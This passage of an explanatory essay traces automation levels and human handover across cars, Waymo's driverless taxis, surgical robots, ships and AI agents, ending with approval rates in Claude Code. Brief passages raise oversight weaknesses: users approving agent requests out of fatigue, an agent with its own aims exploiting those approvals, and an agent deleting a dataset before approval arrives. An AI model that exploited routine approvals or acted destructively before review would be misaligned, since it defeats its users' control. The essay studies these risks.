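Another response is to keep Level 3 and give people more time. Zhang and colleagues expected only small gains from new kinds of alert in cars that already used sound or vibration. They recommended longer-range sensors, warnings sent between vehicles, and better preparation of drivers. They also wanted to ban handheld tasks wherever urgent takeovers are possible, with a fixed or head-up display as a safer alternative.

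At 130 km/h, a radio message from a car two kilometres ahead could warn the driver about the roadworks almost a minute in advance. The driver could put the phone away, look around and take over without hurrying. No message would help with a tyre that falls off the lorry in front, so the car would still have to deal with that alone.

Lower speed also gives the driver more time to take back control, as the first UN limit did, but the German systems show that it hurts sales. A maker that wants a higher speed has to pay for better sensors or accept more handovers at short notice. Better computers and cheaper sensors could make this choice easier, and S&P Global, an analyst firm, forecasts that the next Level 3 systems will be more viable than the first. The products planned for 2028 will be the first real test of that forecast.

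### Steering together

A third response is to avoid the handover by having the person and the machine steer at the same time. Sheridan's group called this sharing control, as opposed to trading it. David Abbink and Joost de Winter of Delft University of Technology debated the choice in front of students for about ten years, with Abbink in favour of sharing and de Winter in favour of trading. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents their arguments, along with Bastiaan Petermeijer's attempt to find common ground.

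Abbink wants the automation to push gently on the steering wheel while the driver holds it. The driver can feel where the car is about to go, and can follow the push or resist it without switching the system off. He argues that this keeps the driver's attention and skill in use, so that if the automation fails, the driver is already steering and doesn't first have to take back control. In one simulator experiment, the sensors failed just before a curve without alerting the driver. Drivers who shared control stayed on the road, while all the drivers who had handed over control ran off it.

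De Winter answers that a complete failure just before a curve is rare, and that shared control improves ordinary driving very little. In one experiment on a narrow road, drivers were on average 8.7 centimetres from the centre of the lane when they steered alone and 7.4 centimetres with shared steering. They also drove faster with shared steering, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7, which could cancel the benefit. If the car starts a lane change that the driver doesn't want, the two will push against each other.

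His strongest evidence comes from an experiment on steering to avoid a pedestrian. He assumed that the automation steered correctly in 99 percent of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the rest. He estimated from the results that there would be 10 collisions in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered alone, 55 if it shared control with a strong push, and 228 with a weak one. The driver's hands on the wheel often prevented a correct manoeuvre.

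Abbink had already set emergency systems aside because they act only at the last moment and nobody relies on them for ordinary driving. De Winter says this excludes the best counterexample. Abbink's distinction seems reasonable, since a car can have shared steering for most of a journey and automatic braking for emergencies. But the estimate shows that keeping a person involved can make the result worse when the machine is right and there is no time to resolve a disagreement between them.

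Petermeijer points out that there is little evidence on whether holding the wheel keeps drivers attentive for long. He was more encouraged by a test-track study in which the automation steered too close to a parked car. Drivers preferred correcting the steering through shared control to taking over completely, even though they had to push against the wheel.

He proposes basing the choice on how early the system can recognise its limits. Trading suits simple roads, where the car can warn the driver well in advance and stop safely if nobody responds, while sharing suits more complicated places, where trouble may arise without warning. In city traffic, it is not known beforehand how long the driver will have to take over, so the driver needs to keep hands on or near the wheel.

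De Winter and colleagues disagree less about Level 3 than the debate suggests. Abbink accepts that trading control is best once the automation is reliable enough for the carmaker to take responsibility while it is on. He argues for sharing control when the driver remains responsible and may have to intervene at any time, as at Level 2. Shared steering could make Level 2 driving safer, but it can't free drivers from keeping their hands on the wheel and their attention on the road, as Level 3 promises to do.

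## The argument that working among people is the central difficulty (2015–2026)

De Winter, Abbink and Petermeijer all assumed that somebody would be in the driving seat. Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody in that seat, so they need neither shared steering nor a handover to a driver. David Mindell argued in his book *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) that companies building such cars had chosen the wrong goal. He drew his evidence from spacecraft, airliners, drones and undersea vehicles, and some of it was first-hand. He had worked on undersea vehicles for 25 years and, according to IEEE Spectrum, had flown more than 1,000 hours as a pilot.

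### Mindell's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Most autonomous machines have to work close to people to be useful and to pay for themselves.
2. People bring intentions, rules and surprises that designers can't fully foresee.
3. A person on the spot can notice and correct some of what the designers missed.
4. The most advanced machines are therefore the ones that collaborate flexibly with people. A machine that works alone has often solved an easier problem.

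Mindell told IEEE Spectrum that engineers had worked out how to make an aircraft take off, avoid weather and land automatically 20 years earlier, but had "barely begun" on one that could do this in crowded airspace, over people's heads and into a busy airport. The two aircraft fly in much the same way, but the second also has to adapt when a controller changes the landing order or another pilot misunderstands an instruction. In MIT News' *Robots and us*, he calls airline pilots "the glue" in an imperfect system because they constantly make small corrections and catch other people's mistakes, including the controllers'.

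Those corrections rarely appear in accident statistics. Investigators write a report on the pilot who made a fatal mistake, but usually not on the one who questioned a wrong altitude in time. Mindell concluded that counting human errors exaggerates what a company would gain by removing the human. The useful comparison is therefore between total accident rates with and without the person.

Mindell called his goal the "perfect five", after the middle of Sheridan's ten-step scale. The name is a little misleading, because at level 5 of that scale the computer acts once a person approves. But as Mindell explained to Guarino in *The Case for the Steering Wheel (and Against Truly Driverless Cars)*, the user of a perfect five can move up and down the scale at will, to an 8 or 9 in some circumstances and a 2 or 3 in others. Sheridan calls this adaptable automation. In a car, a perfect five might relieve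 the driver enough to send a text message, but not enough to sleep.

The text message example shows how hard this would be. A driver who texts while the car drives, but who may have to take over, is either doing the job of a Level 3 driver or failing to supervise the car as a Level 2 driver must. Every move down the scale is also a handover to the driver, with the delays measured in the takeover experiments.

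Hathaway's review of Mindell's book, also titled *Our Robots, Ourselves*, lists fading skills, wandering attention and growing reliance on automation among the difficulties Mindell expected. Mindell suspected that Google had removed the steering wheel to avoid them. He considered them hard but probably soluble, and thought Google had taken on worse ones instead. Its cars would have to identify every nearby object correctly, use perfectly up-to-date maps and avoid all software faults. The roboticist Ken Goldberg, who reviewed the book for *Nature*, similarly concluded that the hardest task is designing the interfaces that keep people involved.

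The book attributes the enthusiasm for driverless cars to three myths:

- **Linear progress:** technology advances from direct human work to remote control and then to full autonomy.
- **Replacement:** machines take over human jobs one for one. Mindell replies that automation usually changes the task, and often makes it more complex.
- **Full autonomy:** robots can operate entirely on their own, now or in the future.

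Critics of the scales had also attacked the ideas of linear progress and replacement.

The third myth is harder to assess, because "on their own" can mean two things. Hathaway highlights the line "only a rock is truly autonomous". If any human instruction or design decision counts as involvement, no useful machine can be fully autonomous, and no taxi service could prove Mindell wrong. But Mindell also made a narrower, testable claim that cars would be safer with a person inside who could still intervene.

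### Apollo and Jason

The first plans for American Moon missions treated astronauts as passengers in a fully automated craft, but astronauts ended up handling many critical functions, including all six landings, partly because of what they had told the engineers. Apollo had a digital computer that turned the pilot's movements of the controls into commands for the spacecraft. According to Mindell, who puts Apollo close to the perfect five, NASA used it to give the crew better control of the landing. Soviet spacecraft of the period were more automated, which he attributes mainly to their less advanced analogue computers.

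Apollo is a good counterexample to linear progress, because the better computer was used with less automation. It is weaker evidence that the astronauts made the landings safer. NASA never landed the same craft without a crew, so nobody knows how often an automatic version would have crashed.

Mindell's other main case is Jason, an undersea vehicle he worked with as a junior engineer at the Deep Submergence Laboratory in Woods Hole, Massachusetts. He joined the laboratory after visiting it in 1988. In *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries*, an excerpt from the book, Mindell (2015) writes that Jason had almost no autonomy. Its onboard computer could do little more than switch lights, instruments and thrusters on and off. Even when Jason held a constant depth automatically, a computer on the ship above did the calculations.

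A cable connected the ship to the vehicle, Jason, so the two had to move together. The crew worked in a control van on the ship's deck. A pilot steered Jason, an engineer monitored its systems and ran the cable winch, and a navigator could shift the ship a few metres by pressing a key. The chief scientist usually sat behind the pilot and directed the dive. Another ten or twenty people could crowd in to watch the screens and argue about what they saw. As Mindell remembers it, this running conversation and the pictures made people feel present on the seabed. If somebody bumped his chair, he might briefly think Jason had hit a rock.

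Engineers in the laboratory's field also built vehicles without a cable. They expected these vehicles to work alone, but underwater communication turned out better than they had foreseen, so they stayed in contact with them as much as they could, even at a few bits per second. The vehicles still came back to the ship for energy and new instructions. Mindell says their autonomy was always "bounded in space and time".

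Jason shows how much a remote machine can gain from a room full of people. The scientists were there to look at the seabed, which was the purpose of the dive, whereas a taxi passenger only wants to arrive. Keeping that passenger involved in the driving therefore needs another justification, such as safety.

### Control by people and work among people

Apollo's landers and Jason also operated where there was hardly anyone to get in the way. They are evidence on how much a person should control a machine. The aircraft approaching a busy airport raises a separate question, which is how many people the machine has to work around. Different machines combine the two in different ways:

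| | Few people to work around | Many people to work around |
|---|---|---|
| **A person controls it closely** | Jason on the seabed | A car that someone drives by hand through a city |
| **It works mostly by itself** | An undersea vehicle on a survey without a cable | A driverless taxi |

The first two steps of Mindell's argument are about working among people, while the conclusion is about giving people control. The third step has to connect them, and it is the most doubtful of the four. A person on the spot can correct the machine's mistakes, but can also get drunk, look at a phone, or override a machine that was right, as in the pedestrian-avoidance experiment that de Winter described. Whether people make the system safer overall depends on the task and could change as machines improve.

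Someone could therefore accept that cities are hard for machines because they are full of people, and still want to remove the driver. Mindell later put more weight on the surroundings. In Robohub's *On the future of human-centered robotics* (2017), he described "situated autonomy", meaning autonomous systems that work well in human environments such as factories and cities. He said that machines had become much better at moving through physical environments but were only beginning to move through human ones. He wondered, for example, whether driverless cars should expect pedestrians to behave differently in different neighbourhoods. A car with no driver could be good or bad at anticipating such differences.

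Driverless taxis are the best available test because they separate the two questions. They have very little human control but operate among many people. If Mindell's third step holds for cars, they should crash more often than cars with drivers.

### Waymo's record on city streets

Mindell pointed out in 2015 that nobody had demonstrated a fully autonomous car that was safer. He expected such cars only in niches with well-controlled conditions, such as Disney World, college campuses, military bases and centres for older people.

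By November 2026 Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid driverless trips a week in 15 American cities, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. The research firm Sacra puts the fleet at about 4,000 vehicles, which means each vehicle averages roughly 18 trips a day. Waymo's Los Angeles service area covers more than 210 square miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

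Waymo regularly compares its own crashes with those of human drivers. Through June 2026, the published comparison covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For the human baseline, it uses police-reported crashes and estimated mileage from the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use. It weights this baseline toward the districts where its taxis drive most, because some districts are more dangerous than others.

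The results imply roughly these numbers of crashes, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo | Average human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even though three crashes is a small number. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for a count of three runs up to about nine, which would still be about 85 percent below the human figure.

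Some other figures depend more on the baseline. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes because NHTSA estimates that about 32 percent of them are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The reduction also ranges from 65 percent in Los Angeles to 90 percent in San Francisco, mostly because the human rates differ (2.49 and 6.71 injury crashes per million miles). Waymo's own rates are close, at 0.86 and 0.67.

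Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts an early comparison over 7.1 million miles, which found 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes than the human baseline. Kusano and colleagues extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). They found 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections and 92 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. In the latest data, front-to-rear crashes improved the least, with injuries down 48 percent. These crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the human baseline.

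Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles that the reinsurer Swiss Re worked on with Waymo. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with recent cars, many with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. Waymo described this study as still under peer review, though a journal had published an earlier one covering 3.8 million miles.

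Waymo did most of these analyses itself, so outside checks matter. The crash reports and the data behind the comparison are public. The Los Angeles Times reviewed the federal data for Los Angeles County and found that Waymo's crashes tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while its crash rate per million miles has fallen each year since 2023. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* examined the mix of crash types for every company that files reports. That method can't measure crash rates, but its results are consistent with Waymo's.

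The baseline has several limits:

- It includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive people, but nobody records how many miles such people drive.
- It covers surface streets only, so it says nothing about freeways.
- It can't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow.
- Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a reliable result.
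- It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. If a driver swerves around a stopped taxi and hits someone else, the comparison doesn't count it.

Empty cars may also distort the injury figures, since they have no occupants to be hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. Waymo answers that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. Empty seats also can't explain the drop in pedestrian injuries.

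But empty miles also expose other people to extra traffic. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, it would have about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, still 64 percent below the human rate of 3.77. This comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage, because human taxi drivers also drive many miles between fares.

There is therefore a strong case that Waymo's taxis crash less than the average driver on these streets. Mindell's statement that there was no evidence for removing human judgement was correct in 2015 but is now out of date.

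### The people who remain

Hathaway reports that Mindell prefers to ask where the people are, who they are, what they are doing, and when, rather than "manned or unmanned?". A driverless taxi still involves people. The passenger picks the destination, and engineers approve each version of the software before release. When Waymo starts using a new type of vehicle, a specialist rides along at first.

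In unusual situations, a Waymo car can also contact a remote assistant for information that helps it interpret its surroundings. The assistant advises or confirms but does not steer. Terrence Fong's robot asked for help in much the same way. Waymo says that remote assistance has been part of the design from the start and has helped the company expand safely, and that an independent audit found the programme in line with industry practice.

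Waymo's taxis are at Level 4, but that rating doesn't show how often a car contacts an assistant or how long it waits for a reply. Those details matter most when many cars need help at once.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 taxis in a city each send one request an hour, and that each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. That is a little over eight hours of work every hour, so a dozen assistants could keep up. If the traffic lights fail and each taxi sends a request every two minutes, the work rises to 250 hours every hour. A dozen assistants are then far too few, because one event has caused all the requests together. Most cars have to wait, and they may block junctions.

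Waymo's taxis shut down during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. If they stopped because they were waiting for confirmation from a human assistant, the fault lay less in the cars' driving than in a division of work that could not cope with a citywide event. Waymo could let the cars handle dark traffic signals unaided, which would remove a check on their decisions, or it could pay many more assistants to be on call, though they would have nothing to do on most days.

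The cars also rely on people for maps. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on roads that someone has already mapped. Mindell had identified Google's need for perfect maps as a weakness, and a road crew can make a map inaccurate in an afternoon.

### School buses, road crews and police

Waymo's best-known failures since late 2025 have mostly involved people who change the rules of the road for a while:

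| Date | What Waymo's cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| By December 2025 | Passed school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out | Recall of about 3,000 vehicles |
| April and May 2026 | Failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California | Pause in freeway trips, then a recall of nearly 3,900 vehicles in June |
| May 2026 | Entered flooded streets in Atlanta and San Antonio | Waymo suspended or restricted some services |
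| 5 November 2026 | Three cars entered an active construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, California | Part of the reason for California's freeway ban |
| 6 November 2026 | One car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco | Part of the reason for California's freeway ban |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from state freeways on 11 November. It called their freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because the cars kept entering places where construction workers were present, The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports. Waymo replied that the recent construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it also stopped freeway trips in its other markets. The company had returned to freeways only in July, after changes meant to solve the same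 problem, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

The ban covers only freeways, and Waymo still operates on California's surface streets. It plans to continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. So where the car has trouble with road crews and police, Waymo is going back to having a person supervise it.

These failures can occur alongside 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians because the two tasks are different. A car has to predict where a pedestrian will move to avoid hitting them, but near a school bus it has to treat the extended arm as an order to stop, even if the next lane is empty. It could pass the bus without touching anything and still endanger a child who is about to cross. The police cars on the freeway were also easy to avoid hitting, but trying to pass them was a mistake.

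The record thus gives some support to a narrower form of Mindell's first two steps. Waymo's cars have coped well with the ordinary movements of people in traffic but have had more trouble with people who are using authority to direct it. Engadget's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* gives flooding as an example of the system's limits, but flooding doesn't fit this pattern because it doesn't involve people's intentions.

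These incidents do not show that human drivers handle such situations better. Many people pass school buses illegally or drive into roadworks, and Waymo's comparison does not show how often they do so per mile. A few incidents among hundreds of thousands of trips a week may be a low rate. But the fleet's cars share the same software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all of them. Three cars entered the closed section near Burlingame. Mindell warned in 2015 that with national use, even minute flaws would cause thousands of deaths. That has not happened, but Waymo's fleet is still tiny compared with the number of cars in the country.

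Shared software also has an advantage, because a successful correction reaches every car. The first correction may not succeed, though, as the freeway problem shows.

Driverless cars can also cause harm without crashing. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026), an opinion article by a climate and transport campaigner in San Diego, points to driverless cars that have blocked ambulances, firefighters and public transport. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, has warned the state that large numbers of stalled cars could block emergency crews in a disaster. If a stalled taxi delays an ambulance by five minutes, the delay may cause a death that Waymo's crash rate would not include.

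### What Mindell's defenders can answer

The prediction about niches has fared badly. Mindell's examples were places with conditions "not changing much", and central San Francisco is nothing like a college campus. A defender could still call mapped streets in mostly warm cities, with no freeways for now, a niche, but that stretches the word too far. Mindell also told MIT News that people were uncomfortable giving control of something as basic as driving to a big, opaque company. Many people now pay to do that, although officials in San Diego and San Francisco want more say over where the cars go or more information about what they do.

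A better reply is that Waymo has been compared with the wrong alternative. Mindell proposed a person with excellent automation who was free to choose how much of it to use, not an average person driving an average car. The insurance comparison with newer cars partly answers this objection, since Waymo's advantage hardly shrank. But those cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, were far from a perfect five, and nobody has built a car that would count as one and driven it for tens of millions of miles. The nearest products on sale are Level 2 systems, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found no lower crash rate for cars that had them. So far, there is measured evidence of a safety benefit for driverless taxis in cities but not for the perfect five.

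Defenders can also correctly point out that people never left, since there are still remote assistants and specialists. This supports Mindell's view that automation moves human work more than it abolishes it. His favourite example is the Predator drone, which its planners imagined without even a ground station but which ended up needing more than 150 people. But the assistants don't support his argument about cars. He argued for "the person on the front lines, whose skin is on the line", who sees events unfold and can change the level of automation at will. A remote assistant is in no danger from the crash, and Waymo's passengers can't take the wheel.

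Mindell's ranking of the two problems has held up better than his advice. He told Guarino that full autonomy is often easier than autonomy embedded in human work. Google's history fits this, since it gave up on a highway assistant that needed a watchful driver and succeeded with a driverless taxi. Full autonomy still took many years and a lot of money, though. Waymo dates from 2009, and in February 2026 it announced a single investment round of $16 billion (Waymo, 2026). And if sharing control with a driver is the harder problem, a company that wants fewer crashes has a good reason to avoid it. Mindell needs a further argument to show that the harder problem is more worth solving. He had one for Jason, where people went to sea to look at the seafloor and discuss what they saw. For a trip across town, he relied mainly on safety and the pleasure of driving.

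Better data would help settle how much human help driverless taxis still need. Waymo's public comparison doesn't include how often its cars contact an assistant or how long they wait for an answer. California requires the company to report where its cars stop away from the kerb and for how long, but according to Hatlestad, Waymo has redacted those figures as confidential.

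## Scales for surgical robots, ships and AI agents (2017–2026)

Since 2017, researchers and regulators have written new scales for surgical robots, ships and AI agents. The scales differ in what changes from level to level, who decides a system's level, and what the person still does at the middle levels.

### Surgical robots

Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a scale for medical robots in *Science Robotics* in 2017. Its six levels resemble those for cars. At Level 0 the robot only follows the surgeon's commands. At Level 1 it guides or steadies the surgeon's movements, such as by resisting a cut outside a safe area. At Level 2 the surgeon hands over one defined task, such as a row of stitches. At Level 3 the robot works out how to do a task, and the surgeon chooses between its plans or approves one. A Level 4 robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, and a Level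 5 robot operates alone.

The lower levels concern who moves the instrument, and the upper levels concern who makes the medical decisions. At the middle levels, the surgeon makes the main decision before the robot acts, usually with time to study the plan. This is easier than a Level 3 driver's job, although the surgeon must still be ready to stop the robot.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a robot for an intended use but doesn't assign it a level. Lee, Baker and colleagues assigned levels themselves in a 2024 review, using an adapted version of the scale. They found 49 surgical robots that the FDA had cleared from 2015 to 2023, and placed 86 percent (about 42) at Level 1, 6 percent (about 3) at Level 3 and none higher. The scarcity of robots at the higher levels may have legal as well as technical causes. Yang and colleagues had already pointed out that a robot that makes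 medical decisions is arguably practising medicine, which the FDA doesn't regulate.

### Ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, defined four degrees of autonomy while it checked which of its treaties would get in the way of autonomous ships:

1. Seafarers on board operate the ship, with some automated processes and decision support.
2. People elsewhere control the ship, with seafarers on board who can take over.
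3. People elsewhere control the ship, with no seafarers on board.
4. The ship's operating system makes decisions and acts by itself.

The degrees of ship autonomy differ largely in where the people are. The crew leaves the ship between the second and third degrees, but the computer need not gain any authority. A ship that someone steers by hand from an office on land therefore ranks above one that mostly steers itself with a crew on the bridge. At the second degree, the people on board are a backup for the people ashore, so the handover is between two groups of humans.

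The IMO wrote the degrees to sort legal questions, and accepted that one ship could operate at several of them during a voyage. It later began work on a code for autonomous ships, with a voluntary version planned for adoption in May 2026. Drafts of the code describe a ship by its modes of operation and the conditions in which it can operate safely, instead of using the four degrees as classes of ship. This description is much closer than a single rank to what the Defense Science Board had asked for. The IMO's working group also agreed that every autonomous ship needs a human master, on board or ashore, who can intervene when necessary.

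### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

AI agents act through tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the role that is left to the user. They take one imaginary agent, give it the same request each time (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States), and describe how it could work at each level:

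| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests search terms and summarises reports on request | Plans and carries out the work |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads and summarises reports | Edits the plan, analyses the data, and can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does the research, and asks which areas to explore further | Comments, pauses the work and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
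| 4. Approver | Does the research, and asks only for missing passwords or for consent to important steps | Supplies what is missing, and approves or refuses |
| 5. Observer | Produces the whole report | Reads the activity log and can shut the agent off |

The agent has the same AI model and tools in every row. Feng and colleagues use this to argue that autonomy is a design decision that a developer can make separately from the agent's capability. This avoids the confusion between authority and competence that Bradshaw and colleagues had complained about.

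They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that does sums all day without supervision has high autonomy but little agency, because with only a calculator it can hardly affect anything. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. So the level doesn't indicate how much damage an agent could do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five roles and places them in a line of scales going back to Sheridan and Verplank, calls for more rigorous governance at higher levels. That is sensible if everything else is equal, but a Level 3 agent with access to a bank account probably needs more governance than a Level 5 agent with only a calculator.

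The developer chooses the agent's level, much as a carmaker does under J3016. Feng and colleagues propose that a third party test the agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent new tools or a new environment.

The proposed test is less convincing. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is too low, a person helps a little more in each round, starting with approvals, and the agent's level depends on the least help it needs to reach the required rate. But that need depends heavily on the agent's competence. An agent built to run alone that gets half its tasks wrong would fail the first round, and the later rounds would offer help it has no way to accept.

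Feng and colleagues say that Level 2 interfaces need careful design because user and agent communicate most often at that level, though they don't say which level is hardest to design. At Level 3, the agent has to know when to consult the user and what the user is likely to know. For Level 4, they ask how to keep users from approving requests without thinking, and how to stop an agent with its own aims from exploiting such approvals.

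### Approval and veto in the car

Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, wrote a scale for in-car agents, the assistants that might set the temperature, send a message or choose a parking space. Six experts proposed levels and voted on them in a two-hour workshop, and three of the researchers then settled the final five:

- **Level 0:** the user does the task without help.
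- **Level 1:** the user does the task, and the system suggests or preselects something.
- **Level 2:** the system does the task if the user approves.
- **Level 3:** the system does the task unless the user vetoes it.
- **Level 4:** the system does the task.

Level 2 (approval) and Level 3 (veto) differ in the same way as levels 5 and 6 of the 1978 list. The researchers then asked 126 drivers, most of them in Germany, which levels they would want for 14 functions, allowing more than one choice for each. Drivers most often chose to do the task without any help (575 times). They chose approval 534 times and veto only 258 times. Only weather updates and ambient lighting averaged above Level 2, and starting a film had the lowest average, at 0.53. Drivers wanted less autonomy where they saw a risk to safety or privacy, or a risk of embarrassment.

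To help designers, Zepf and colleagues also trained models to predict the preferred level from a function's characteristics. Veto was the hardest level to predict, and the models did barely better than chance on it. Differences between functions explained only a fifth of the variation in preferences, and differences between people explained another fifth. The rest came from particular people's views of particular functions, and from noise. A designer who picks one level for everybody will therefore annoy many drivers.

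The survey recorded what people said they wanted after reading a description of a function, without context or experience of the agent. Someone who asks for approval rights in a questionnaire may feel differently after the agent has asked for approval fifty times.

### What "leads" means at Anthropic

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses levels to track how far AI does the company's own research. The scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks in the way that O\*NET, an American database of occupations, divides up other jobs. The levels mean the following:

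| Level | AI's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Not used | None | Does everything |
| 1. Marginal | Occasional help with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text | Works much as before |
| 2. Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3. Collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Makes the decisions and puts the parts together |
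| 4. Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects the course and approves the results |
| 5. Autonomous | Does the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reported on the company's own work. Claude led 26 percent of that work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and more than 90 percent was at Level 3 or above, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. None was at Level 5, so roughly two-thirds was at Level 3, where a person still directs the work closely.

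When Claude "leads", a person still makes the request, supervises the work and approves the result, so the term doesn't mean that Claude decides what to investigate. That approval may come only at the end of a task, too late to prevent an agent from deleting a dataset halfway through.

Like the 1978 list, this scale mixes variables. The lower levels differ mainly in how useful the AI is, and the upper levels differ mainly in who directs the work.

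These scales are meant to describe what happens in practice, unlike the driving levels. Epoch AI rated its tasks by judgement and called the ratings quite subjective. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how people and AI had done the tasks, and separate Claude graders assigned the levels. This method can cover far more tasks than a panel of experts could, but the graders are the same kind of system as the one they grade. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

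The three scales for agents don't line up:

| Arrangement | Feng and colleagues | In-car scale | Epoch AI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person works and the software helps | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Both do substantial parts | 2 | No level | 3 |
| The agent does most of the work and takes guidance | 3 | No level | 4 |
| The agent asks before it acts | 4, for important steps only | 2 | No level |
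| The agent acts unless someone vetoes | No level | 3 | No level |
| The agent acts alone | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Depending on the scale, "Level 4" can mean that the agent asks permission, that it never does, or that a person supervises it. The scales also use role names inconsistently. In one of the scales that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares, the AI is the consultant at Level 2, while in Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles, the user is the consultant at Level 3. *Defining AI Agents* also states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but whether that is true depends on the scale. Level 5 of the user-role scale requires only that the user has no part in the work, which a simple background program can satisfy.

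### An agent that books travel

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a three-night trip to Lisbon for under €900. The agent finds a flight for €240.

An agent that needs the user's approval to buy a ticket first shows the times, baggage allowance and refund rules, but the fare may rise before a sleeping user answers. If the user has only a veto, the agent announces that it will buy the ticket in 30 minutes unless the user objects, and a user who is asleep may wake up with a ticket for the wrong day.

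The refund rules matter as much as the level of automation. If the airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours, a user who wakes up to a wrong ticket can still get the money back. A designer could reasonably let the agent book a refundable hotel unless the user vetoes it, but require the user's approval for a nonrefundable flight. The same agent would then operate at two levels within one task.

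The designer also has to decide how often to ask. Say that the trip takes 60 actions. Of these, 45 only read web pages, and the other 15 change something, such as filling in a form or reserving a seat. Four of the 15 spend money. For someone who makes 20 trips a year, the numbers (all invented) work out as follows:

| The agent asks before | Requests per trip | Requests per year |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 60 | 1,200 |
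| Every action that changes something | 15 | 300 |
| Every purchase | 4 | 80 |
| Carrying out the whole itinerary | 1 | 20 |

If one in a hundred of the year's 300 requests is wrong, the user should refuse three. A user who approves everything without reading will be right 297 times, and most of those approvals will make reading seem like a waste of time. Approval then becomes routine, which is the same complacency that Bainbridge described in control rooms.

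Asking for approval less often helps only if the agent asks about the right actions. A rule that requires approval for purchases wouldn't cover sending a passport number to an unknown website, which the user can't undo. Feng and colleagues list a related open problem, that an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions may still fail to recognise one. Asking the user to approve a whole itinerary at once has another weakness, because a wrong date is easy to overlook among 15 correct details.

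### What users do with the requests

The best data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. In early 2026 it asked for approval by default before every file change and command, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93 percent of the requests, and warns of "approval fatigue". By August the company put the figure at 97 percent. The two figures may cover different sets of requests, so they are weak evidence of a rise.

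A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, compares the approval rate with another figure from Anthropic, which is that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. Users evidently exercise judgement on some requests. But people have preferences about plans, and once they have accepted one, most of the steps that follow from it should be acceptable too.

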